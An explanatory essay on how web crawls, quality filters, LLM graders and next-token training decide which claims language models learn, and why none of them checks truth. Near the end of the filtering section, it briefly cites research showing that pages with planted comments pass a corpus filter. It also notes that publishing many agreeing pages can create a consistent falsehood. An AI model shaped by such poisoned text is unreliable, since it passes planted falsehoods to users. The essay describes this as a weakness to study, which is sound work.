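# Who decides what counts as true when AI models learn from the open web

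## How much text do language models learn from, and could people check it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of the writing comes from the open web, meaning pages that anyone, including an automated program, can fetch without payment or login. The open web includes encyclopedias and court records as well as advertising, rumour, propaganda and honest mistakes, so the text contradicts itself on medicine, history, politics and many other subjects. Even so, a chatbot tends to give one answer to a question.

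Developers shape that answer indirectly when they set rules for which pages to keep. The answer also depends on how often different claims appear and on the judgments of people whom companies pay to compare answers. Governments and owners sometimes try to influence it too, but no editor chose it claim by claim. Following a page from the web to a finished answer shows where each influence comes in.

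### From web page to answer

Collecting the text begins with a crawl, a set of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Many developers start from the crawls of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that gives its archive away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release that took two weeks to gather and holds 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. If a claim appears only on pages the crawler missed, it is excluded before anyone has looked at it.

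Developers then cut the crawl down to a corpus, the body of text a model trains on. Companies rarely explain this step in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules about spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and deleting copies left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion of these entered the training mix, or one in eighty of the documents crawled. The last cut used a quality filter, an automatic rule or classifier that decides which pages enter the corpus. This one scored pages by their resemblance to texts the team had picked as good examples, and the highest-scoring pages could be included up to seven times. None of these steps checked the documents' claims against evidence.

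Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the computing. The model processes the corpus in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It predicts each next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token on the page a little more likely next time. This stage treats whatever is on the page as correct, true or not, and a claim that many pages repeat leads to many such adjustments. If pages give two different dates for a battle, nobody chooses between them, and the date the model learns depends largely on how many pages give each one. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Wikipedia's share is somewhat larger in practice, because the team later added a short stage of 100 billion tokens, of which 3% were questions and answers that a model had generated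 from Wikipedia and nearly 6% were generated the same way from Reddit.

In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to shape how the model answers. This takes far less text than pretraining: for Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining with 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mostly governs how it expresses that knowledge. If so, developers decide during post-training which of several absorbed claims a user will see. They usually pay raters to judge or compare answers, then train a reward model on the raters' choices to score further answers automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the model itself for part of this work. *DeepSeek-V4*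 (2026) describes a set-up in which the model being trained also grades answers to questions that have no easy check, following written criteria and needing only a small set of human annotations.

The last choice comes after training, when a user asks a question. Many chatbots use retrieval, fetching web pages at that moment and drawing on them in the answer. DeepSeek's model has separate special markers for classifying whether a question needs a web search, writing the search queries, and classifying how authoritative the sources must be. If the model classifies a question as not needing a search, it answers from its training corpus, however old or lopsided that corpus is on the subject.

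### How large the corpora are

Early corpora were small enough for developers to know what was in them. *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture by Held, puts the corpus of BERT, a 2018 Google model, at about 3 billion tokens, all from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 400 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year, and lists 15 trillion tokens each for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024.

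Developers have since trained models on much more text than that. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, trained its model on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and DeepSeek's newer corpus has more than 32 trillion. Of these text corpora, the largest with an exact published figure is Alibaba's, which has 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

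Programs write some of the text that language models learn from. A data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee that trained on 17 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) attributes about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens to programs that rephrased web pages. The rephrased text can repeat a mistake from the original page in better prose.

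The public figures for the most widely used models are much vaguer. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, on a form that offers three size bands. OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and xAI ticked the same box in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). That band has no upper limit. Maynard, who compares these filings, found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model of only three billion parameters all in it. A broader review of 80 summaries, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, found many of them vague or incomplete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that open weights do not mean open data, so publishing a finished model does not in itself give outsiders the corpus they would need to check. When Thinking Machines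 Lab released a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, the programmer Willison, in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in its data documentation.

### How long checking would take

If people had access to the corpus, they would have 15 trillion tokens to check, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so reading the corpus once would take one person about 375,000 working years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that an average college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words. The corpus contains roughly as many words as 32,000 such people have encountered in total.

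Checking the text would take longer than reading it. If the text contains one checkable claim per 20 words, it contains about 560 billion claims, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 47 million working years. Both rates are assumed round numbers, not measurements. The table applies the same rates to several documented corpora.

| Model | Tokens | Working years to read | Working years to check | Source for size |
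|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 148,000 | 19 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 375,000 | 47 million | Epoch AI |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 425,000 | 53 million | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 500,000 | 63 million | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| DeepSeek-V4 | over 32 trillion | 800,000 | 100 million | *DeepSeek-V4* |
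| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 900,000 | 113 million | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |

These figures are rough, and most of their flaws make them too high. Some of the tokens are computer code, which contains few claims about the world, and some pages appear several times. The conversion from tokens to words is also less accurate for languages other than English. But even at one claim per 100 words and one minute per check, checking the 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 900,000 working years.

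A better objection is that nobody needs to check the same claim twice. If each claim appeared a thousand times on average, the checking would take 47,000 working years instead of 47 million, which a very large organisation could conceivably pay for. But somebody would have to work out which of the 560 billion statements make the same claim in different words, and that is also too much work for people to do by hand. The saving therefore depends on how far people can trust machines to match and judge claims.

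Images are quicker to check than written claims, but large image datasets are still too big for one person to check. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images, which developers used to train well-known image generators. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that a person who looked at each image for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years to finish. One second is enough to see that a picture shows a dog, but checking whether the caption names the right breeder would take longer.

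### Why spot checks do not solve the problem

Checking a random sample works very well for estimating what share of the claims in a corpus are false. Suppose a team draws 10,000 claims at random from the 15-trillion-token corpus and finds 300 of them false. At ten minutes per claim, this takes less than one working year and shows that about 3% of the claims in the corpus are false, give or take a third of a percentage point. But that means about 17 billion of the corpus's 560 billion claims are false, and the team has identified only 300 of them.

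A company could target its checking better by sampling different parts of the corpus separately. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 groups. Checking 10,000 claims from each group would take around 400 working years, which a large company could afford, and would show which groups were least accurate. But each group holds some 20 million pages on average, and discarding a whole group would also discard the true claims in it.

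Sampling helps least with rare subjects. A subject that accounts for one claim in a million, such as a little-known disease or the politics of a small district, still has more than half a million claims in this corpus. A random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one of them. Every claim about the disease could be false and the overall estimate would stay at 3%, so the estimate is of little use to someone asking about that disease.

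Researchers at Stanford's Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion images, as Buschek and Thorp recount. A thousand images in 5.85 billion is about one in six million. If there were no others, an inspector picking at random would have to look at more than 17 million images to have a 95% chance of finding one. The problem here was illegal content rather than false statements, but finding false claims that rare would also take a targeted search, which requires knowing the falsehoods beforehand.

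### What "true" gets confused with

Even a team with unlimited time would have to agree on what it was checking for. A claim can be true, verifiable in a source, widely believed or well written, and people who discuss training data easily confuse these properties. Suppose a bridge opened in 1911, but the mason put 1912 on its plaque by mistake and the guidebooks copied the date. Several sources now support 1912, almost everyone in the town believes it, and a tourist site repeats it in clean, well-organised prose. The correct year appears only in a badly spelled forum post by the engineer's granddaughter.

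A quality filter would tend to keep the tourist site and drop the forum post. Pretraining would reinforce 1912 because more pages include that year. Retrieval that required an authoritative source would find a guidebook, and a check would confirm that the guidebook supports the answer. The user would get the wrong year even though every stage had worked as its designers intended.

Careful writing, good sources and wide agreement tend to go with accuracy, which is why models know as much as they do without anyone having checked their corpora. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, DeepSeek's largest new model scored 55.2% after pretraining, against 28.3% for its predecessor. The new model is more than twice the size, so better data can account for only part of the gain, but the company describes no fact-checking step among its data filters. Alibaba used an automatic system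 to label over 30 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and the properties it names are educational value, field, domain and safety, not accuracy. These signs of accuracy fail when a falsehood is well written, well sourced and popular, and readers are least likely to catch such falsehoods.

The term "ground truth" can cause the same confusion. In machine learning, it means the labels that a project treats as correct when training and testing a model, whoever supplied them, though the phrase suggests established fact. NVIDIA, for example, built a set of factual questions by extracting statements from a copy of Wikipedia and having one of Alibaba's models turn each statement into a question, with the article's version treated as the correct answer. Adding these questions to the training of a smaller NVIDIA model raised its score on a multiple-choice version of the SimpleQA test from about 40 to 50, so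 the labels were useful. For another set, on American federal regulations, NVIDIA had a second Alibaba model judge whether each answer was correct, so the ground truth was one model's opinion of another model's work.

Some bad labels are easy to spot. LAION used a Google program to sort its captions by language, and the program labelled more than 34 million of them Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Buschek and Thorp looked at these captions and found mostly English. A wrong year in a question built from an encyclopedia article is harder to spot because it looks like any other year. If a test used that year as ground truth, a model would lose marks for giving the right one.

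## Who chooses which web pages a model learns from?

People write the rules for which pages a crawler fetches and which of those a developer's filters keep, and programs apply those rules billions of times. Most of the rules concern how many other sites link to the page's site, how the page is written and what subject it covers.

### How Common Crawl picks pages

Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search companies had. The organization remained tiny for years. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, who together made up two thirds of its staff at the time. Baack also reviewed 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least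 30 had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl's archive.

Baack describes how the crawler chose pages between 2017 and 2023. It started from a database of known addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and each crawl had room for three to five billion. To decide which to fetch, Common Crawl gave every domain (a whole site, such as bbc.co.uk) a score called harmonic centrality. For each other domain, a program counts the smallest number of links that lead from there to the domain in question. It then adds up the reciprocals of those distances:

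H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other domains y

Under harmonic centrality, a domain one link away adds 1 to a site's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. A site with 10 domains linking to it directly and 100 domains two links away would score 60. Domains at the same distance count equally, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. Common Crawl's staff chose harmonic centrality because they thought it let in less spam.

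Domains with higher scores got more of their pages into the crawl. The program added points for pages it had never fetched or had not fetched for some time, and adjusted the cut-off score until the crawl reached its planned size. About half the pages in each crawl had also appeared in earlier ones. Common Crawl did not copy any site in full, including Wikipedia.

A national newspaper with thousands of incoming links therefore gets many pages into the archive, while a new local site with few may get none. If people share a site's address only on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, the crawler never finds the site. Because the crawler runs from the United States, a multilingual site may send it the English version. The crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers a "very, very small" part of the web.

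Staff intervene manually only to keep the crawler out of networks of spam pages. They deliberately leave in hate speech because people who study it need examples, and the director told Baack that judging content is up to whoever uses the data. Most developers in Baack's review used a version of the archive that someone else had already filtered, so a few filter designers have judged the content for a large number of models.

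### Links that Reddit users upvoted

OpenAI used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, to choose the web pages that GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from. It collected pages linked from posts with at least three "karma" (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), but excluded Wikipedia. Users voted on posts they found interesting, funny or infuriating, and no one had asked them to judge whether the linked pages were accurate.

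OpenAI did not publish the corpus, but others built a public replica called OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that 1% of the replica's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each, and the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was also in the top ten. The voters were an unusual group too. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

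The rule had one advantage for accuracy. Reddit users often link to large news organisations, which employ editors, so editors had already checked some of the pages. But a link needed only three upvotes, and a hoax that amused a few people could get those as easily as a careful report could.

### Resemblance to a reference corpus

Reddit users have linked to only a small part of the web, and OpenAI needed far more text to train GPT-3, released in 2020. It kept the upvoted pages as examples of good writing and looked for more like them. To do this, it trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish a reference corpus from a random sample of Common Crawl. The reference corpus was text that the developers assumed to be good, and it consisted of the upvoted pages, Wikipedia and books.

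This kind of classifier gives each word or short phrase a positive weight if it is more common in the reference corpus and a negative weight if it is more common in the random crawl. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases on the page and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI kept mostly high-scoring pages, along with a random selection of lower-scoring ones.

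Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work done at Apple, set out what a perfect classifier of this kind would compute. If p is the probability of finding a given page in each pile, the score is:

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(crawl))

A page that is nine times as likely to appear in the reference corpus as in the random crawl scores 0.9. The formula doesn't measure whether the page is true, so two pages that differ only in whether they date a bridge to 1911 or 1912 would get practically the same score.

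Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strictly filtered text, using several reference corpora. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on a test of school science questions, but with most of the reference corpora, the strictest filtering made the models worse at predicting the text of the reference corpus itself. The formula also explains this result. A page can earn a high score by being unlike the random crawl as well as by being like the reference corpus, so much of the benefit comes from removing junk. The researchers concluded that "quality", as these filters measure it, is close to similarity of style or subject.

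Wikipedia became the usual reference corpus. Meta used it to filter web pages for its first LLaMA model, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM. Wikipedia's volunteer editors ask for sources and remove claims that lack them, but the classifier uses only the wording of the finished articles, so it can favor pages written in an encyclopedic style that have no sources. The articles also reflect who writes them. A fairly small number of editors produce most of the content, and they are less likely than other people to live in rural areas. Gururangan and colleagues note that seven of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often are American presidents.

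Reddit votes continued to influence which web pages were selected after GPT-2, through the reference texts used for filtering. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, used pages shared on Reddit with at least three upvotes as its reference for selecting text from Common Crawl, and set the cut-off according to how much text it needed. DCLM, a large public dataset from 2024, used as its reference answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and a collection of example instructions and replies.

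### Does a high score mean that a page is true?

Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding OpenAI's filter from its published description, because they could not get the original. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of reference text, drawn equally from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, from 240 million words of Common Crawl from September 2019. On text not used in training, the rebuilt filter told the two apart 91.7% of the time.

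They then used the filter to score articles from news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that judges how factual an outlet's reporting is. About 9,900 articles came from outlets with high ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. If the filter's scores had tracked accuracy, the first group should have scored higher.

They compared the groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which calculates the share of each group that falls below every possible score and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value was 0.085, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 8.5% of the time if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%.

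The groups may well differ slightly, since a result like this does not prove that they are equal. But with this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of only about two percentage points, so wherever a developer had set the cut-off, the filter would have kept nearly the same share of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets.

The test has some weaknesses. The ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles, and an outlet that invents stories about vaccines may still report football results correctly. Media Bias/Fact Check relies on human judgment, and the rebuilt filter may differ from OpenAI's in ways nobody outside the company can check. Both groups of articles were also written as news, so the filter had little difference in style to detect, though a developer would face the same problem in a crawl, where misinformation sites often look like newspapers.

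The filter did respond strongly to other features of a text, especially its topic. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The schools vary widely in wealth and location, but their newspapers publish similar kinds of writing. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

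Where the school was mattered as well, though much less. The team compared average scores at 968 schools while holding the other factors constant. Each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- local homes worth twice as much
- a school with four times as many students

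These effects are modest individually, but they add up. A newspaper from a school in an entirely urban county would score about 11 points higher on average than one from a school in an entirely rural county, if the urban school's neighbourhood also had homes worth four times as much and 40 percentage points more graduates. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample was also not random, because it included only schools that used a particular website template. The results don't show how the filter treats adults' writing or text from other countries.

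Two smaller comparisons gave similar results. On 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays about group travel, which tend to be personal, scored poorly. The filter also gave Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower scores than amateur fan fiction.

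### Grading by a language model

Since 2024, many developers have used a language model to grade pages against written instructions. The best-known example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 15 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and used Meta's Llama 3 to grade 460,000 of the pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading every page with Llama would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate its grades, ran that on the whole collection and kept pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

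The Hugging Face team set the standard here. They told Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it tended to favour highly technical pages such as summaries of scientific papers. The finished dataset contains relatively more about education, history and politics, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. When the team tested the small classifier, they treated Llama's grades as correct, so its 82% score measures agreement with Llama rather than accuracy.

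Developers still use the method. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-language model for mobile phones, follows the same steps with a grader from the French company Mistral. Others have replaced the single grade with many. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that one number hides too much, since a page can be educational and also out of date or full of advertising. Their models label each page for 18 properties, including reasoning, commercial bias and how quickly the content goes out of date. These properties do not include factual accuracy, and neither do the nine qualities in the grading instructions of *CuraWeb* (2026), which range from spelling and coherence to practical helpfulness and safety.

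Some graders do have instructions about truth. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026) printed the full instructions they wrote for an experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. The instructions give linguistic quality a weight of 40%, knowledge value 40%, and safety and reliability together 20%. Pages score poorly on safety and reliability for "blatant misinformation, conspiracy theories, pseudoscience", and also for hate speech or dangerous content.

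If Gemini followed the weights exactly, a beautifully written, detailed page whose central claim is false could lose the entire 20% and still score 4 out of 5. The team kept whole groups of similar pages when a sample from the group averaged 3 or more. Under the instructions, faults such as gibberish, hate speech and lists of links bring an automatic zero, but misinformation does not. In practice Gemini gives one overall grade and may not do the arithmetic, so it could mark the false page down further.

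Gemini also receives only the instructions and the text, so it has to check the page against what it learned in its own training. That is probably enough to recognise a famous conspiracy theory, but it would not help with the date on the bridge. Gemini read fewer than 10% of the passages in the experiment. The rest got their grades from similar passages, which works well for gibberish but less well for accuracy, because a true article and a false one on the same subject can look very similar.

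*Introspective X Training* (2026) goes a little further by making "fact density/accuracy" one of five separate scores. But that score combines how many facts a page contains with whether they are right, and a page could contain plenty of factual claims, many of them wrong.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style alone can change a page's score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two newer ones from NVIDIA. The average score rose with all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for the others. Between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed the usual cut-off of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or less.

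They also asked students to grade 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students grading each one. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting. The rewriting may also have introduced some mistakes.

If a page's score goes up when only its style has changed, the score is partly a measure of style. The experiment did not compare true pages with false ones, so it does not show whether the newer filters would separate reliable news from unreliable news better than GPT-3's did. A filter may also let through text that a page's owner never wrote. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), 47.1% of pages carrying planted comments passed the quality filter used for Olmo 3's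 corpus.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Developers can reasonably reply that they do not need to agree on what quality means, because they can train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text and compare their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models this way and caught at least one mistake. They had assumed that deleting every page that also appeared in a newer crawl would improve the older crawls. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse for training than the nine tenths they had deleted, and it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

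In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, from 46% to 57%. These tests have correct answers, and a filter that filled the corpus with bad science would probably lower the scores, so the gains are some evidence that filtering helps models get facts right.

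But the facts tested are mostly those found in textbooks. Neither test covers what happened in a local election last month or whether a rumour about a company is true, so a filter could let in any amount of falsehood on such subjects without lowering the model's score. It also helps that the filter and the test focus on similar material. Penedo and colleagues asked for grade-school knowledge, and the biggest gain came on grade-school science. Nait Saada and colleagues went further and used questions from ARC as the reference corpus, which produced the best ARC scores of any reference corpus they tried.

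The gains also depend on the set-up. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier to three datasets and trained models of three sizes, ARC scores improved by 11% on average. Scores on seven other tests, including MMLU, changed by about 1% or less, and most fell slightly. Their own method did better on every test. They used different models and less training text than Penedo and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

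### Publishers that refuse to be crawled

Many publishers now refuse to let crawlers collect their pages, which leaves fewer pages to filter. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers a site does not want and the pages they should avoid. Crawlers do not have to obey these files, but Common Crawl does.

Reliable news sites refuse far more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, as Gururangan and colleagues had. Their figures for May 2025 cover the sites that had a robots.txt file:

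| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bar Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

The difference had grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its own crawler, 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. Reputable sites tend to be more popular and may have more staff to manage crawler access, but that does not seem to explain the whole difference. Ten of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most visited sites placed no limits on AI crawlers.

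Suppose a crawl contains nine news pages from reputable sites for every one from a misinformation site. If 48.3% of the reputable sites' pages and 3.1% of the misinformation sites' pages disappeared from the crawl, the misinformation share would rise from 10% to about 17%. A filter like GPT-3's would barely reduce that share, because it keeps nearly the same proportion of both kinds of page.

The real change may be smaller, for several reasons. Some sites also block crawlers outright by refusing to send them the page, and reputable and misinformation sites differ less in how often they do this. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked a visitor identifying itself as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. With another name associated with Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers did not examine any company's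 corpus, and a developer that wants a newspaper's articles can pay the publisher for them.

Refusals also have little effect on pages that a crawler has already copied. FineWeb draws on crawls going back to 2013, long before most publishers objected. Those copies stay in the archive unless a publisher gets them removed, as the New York Times did. The shortage of reliable reporting is therefore likely to be worst for recent events, for which no older copies exist.

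## When pages disagree, which claim does a model repeat?

Filters select pages mostly by style and subject, so the pages that pass still disagree about dates, death tolls and cures. The claim a model repeats depends partly on how many pages make it and partly on whether the pages that contradict it agree with one another.

### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next on the page. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was close to 1, and very large if it was close to 0. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the page is true, so a false sentence brings the same penalty as a true one that the model predicted equally well.

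Take the bridge that opened in 1911 although its plaque gives 1912. Suppose that 20% of the pages about it give 1911 and 80% give 1912. If a model gives 1911 a probability of p and 1912 the rest, its average penalty is:

penalty = −0.2 log(p) − 0.8 log(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when the model gives 1911, the true date, a probability of 0.2, the same as the share of pages that give that date. The penalty is then 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gave 1911 a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of 3.69, so further training would push it back towards the wrong date.

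A model that copies frequencies in this way can still get most answers right, because people who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones. Suppose 100 pages answer a question. Fifty give the correct answer, and the other fifty are split evenly among five different errors. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. If it picks the most probable answer, it will be right even though half the pages are wrong. It would still be right if only 20 pages were correct and the other 80 were split evenly among eight errors.

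If all fifty wrong pages make the same error, the correct answer and the error each get 0.5, and one more page with the error would put the error ahead. Such errors are consistent falsehoods, which are false claims that recur in the same form or follow a regular rule. Examples include old superstitions and mistakes that one reference book copies from another. Someone can also create a consistent falsehood deliberately by publishing many pages that agree.

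A model learns from every copy of a claim, whether or not the writer checked it. If ten guidebooks copy a date from the same plaque, that date counts ten times. Developers delete duplicate pages, but a reworded copy can survive. A developer who repeats the best-scoring pages in training also repeats their mistakes.

### An experiment with contradictory mathematics

Real models learn how often each claim appears, but they also learn patterns that run through many pages. True statements might fit those patterns better than false ones. If so, training could favour true answers even when false ones are equally common.

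In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in each corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

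Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. The frequency example shows why this is misleading: the correct answer beats any single error by 0.5 to 0.1 even if the model does nothing but copy. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error-writing program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and added up their probabilities:

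share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all the wrong answers)

A model that only copies frequencies has a share of exactly 0.5, no matter how many forms the errors take. Krestnikov uses this figure as the null, the result expected if the model has no preference.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, a real but modest preference. The same model gave the correct answer 77.6% when Krestnikov compared it only with the single error in the corpus, so most of that apparent preference came from the scattering of the errors. A second corpus from a different program gave almost the same share with random errors, 59.4%.

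On the main corpus, the correct answer's share was only 18.6% to 44.1% in smaller models, partly because very small models spread some of their probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training. The low shares therefore do not mean that these models favored errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related set of problems with no errors, the correct answer got only 64.1%.

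With one consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov used only problems whose two solutions were equally long, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. The models' own solutions also got worse. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter models got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% right after training with the false rules.

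Making the false rule more common than the correct one led the model to favor the false answer more often. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model scored the false answer higher in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90% of them. In both cases, the model favored the false answer at a higher rate than the false rule appeared in the solutions.

At 86 million parameters, the model did favor the correct answer over one consistent error, with the correct answer's share at 55.6%. That error added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception, so it is not yet clear which consistent errors a model will learn.

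A later experiment used larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, to test whether errors need a single rule to compete with the truth. Each wrong answer was the right one plus an offset. In one corpus, the program picked the offset at random. In another, it picked the offset from a list of ten according to the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. Krestnikov calls this a learnable selector. The table gives the correct answer's share, where 50% again means no preference.

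| How the corpus picks its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share returned to about 49%. The model assigned less probability to the correct answer as the errors became more predictable.

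But at 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, so the models had not simply adopted the learnable errors. The correct answer's share fell below 50% only because other possible wrong answers also received some probability. The saved results can't show whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less sure of the arithmetic, because Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models.

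The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as demonstrated. Training a model to predict text is mathematically close to compressing it. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while each random error has to be memorised separately, so a model might favour correct answers because they take less space to store. If so, false rules that take more space should do worse against the correct one. Krestnikov tried false rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored numbers, but the correct answer's share did not rise: it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. In another test, replacing one false rule with two raised the correct answer's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper had treated the increase to 79% as its main evidence.

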